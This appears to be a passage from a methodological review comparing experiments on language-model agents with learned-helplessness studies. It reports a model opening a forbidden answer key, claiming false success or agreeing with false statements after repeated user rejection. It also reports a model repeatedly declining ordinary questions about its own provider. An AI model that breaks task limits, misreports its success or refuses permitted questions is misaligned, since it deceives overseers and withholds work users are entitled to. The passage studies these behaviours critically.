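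Gumaan studied agents that repeat failed calls. Six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, read a transcript containing a failed tool call and its error message. The average probability of repeating that call, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement still produced 83% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from having the call in the context, not from anything the model learned about failure.

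In a further test, one of these models chose its own actions in 24 solvable tasks. Of its failed actions, 31% exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting failed attempts from the transcript raised the figure to 80%, because this put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake, and it always chose its most likely reply. The agents could end their failures by making a correct call, so all were in the controlling position. There was no yoked group and no untreated group starting a later task, so the results cannot show an effect of lacking control. A helpless dog stops trying, but these agents kept repeating failed calls, so a yoked experiment should count repeated calls separately from quitting.

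The analogy with helplessness is even weaker for refusals. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, examined one 86-turn conversation in which a model readily analysed other companies but repeatedly declined similar questions about its own provider. Lee calls this selective withholding "learned incapacity" and uses learned helplessness as an analogy, without making a causal claim.

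The conversation has none of the three groups in a yoked experiment. No fresh copy of the model received the same questions, so the conversation can't show whether the refusals depended on what came before. The proposed explanation also doesn't fit the definition of an uncontrollable outcome. Lee suggests that training gives low reward to answers on sensitive subjects. If so, refusing gets more reward than answering, so the reward depends on what the model does. A better comparison would be an animal that stops making a response because the experimenter punishes it.

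In Soligo and colleagues' experiment on distress-like replies, Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns in which the user rejected its answers to impossible puzzles. When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead, the score stayed near 1.7, so being stuck on a puzzle does not by itself explain the rise. The rejected model was in the yoked position, since nothing it wrote could stop the rejections, and the model with neutral replies was close to an untreated one. But no model could end the rejections, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being rejected from the effect of having no control over it. Overmier and Seligman's first comparison of shocked and unshocked dogs had the same limitation.

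Jhaveri and colleagues also tested what Gemma did next. After up to seven rejections, or as many neutral replies, it had an opportunity to claim false success, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or quit. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from opening the answer key, which is an active attempt to finish the task rather than passivity. The effect did not extend to a separate arithmetic task, where rejected models corrected errors as well as before.

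A measure of frustration taken from Gemma's internal activity modestly predicted its misbehaviour, with each standard deviation increase raising the odds by about 31%. The frustration visible in its replies did not predict misbehaviour, so an experimenter who judged the effect of rejection by the tone of the replies might miss what matters for behaviour.

Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment also lacks a controlling group. They could add one by letting one copy of the agent stop the rejections, for example by asking the user for a hint. Its yoked partner would get rejections and neutral replies on the same turns, whatever it wrote. If both copies then opened the answer key equally often, and more often than copies that had received only neutral replies, rejection would be the likely cause. If the yoked copy opened it more often than the controlling copy, control would matter as well.
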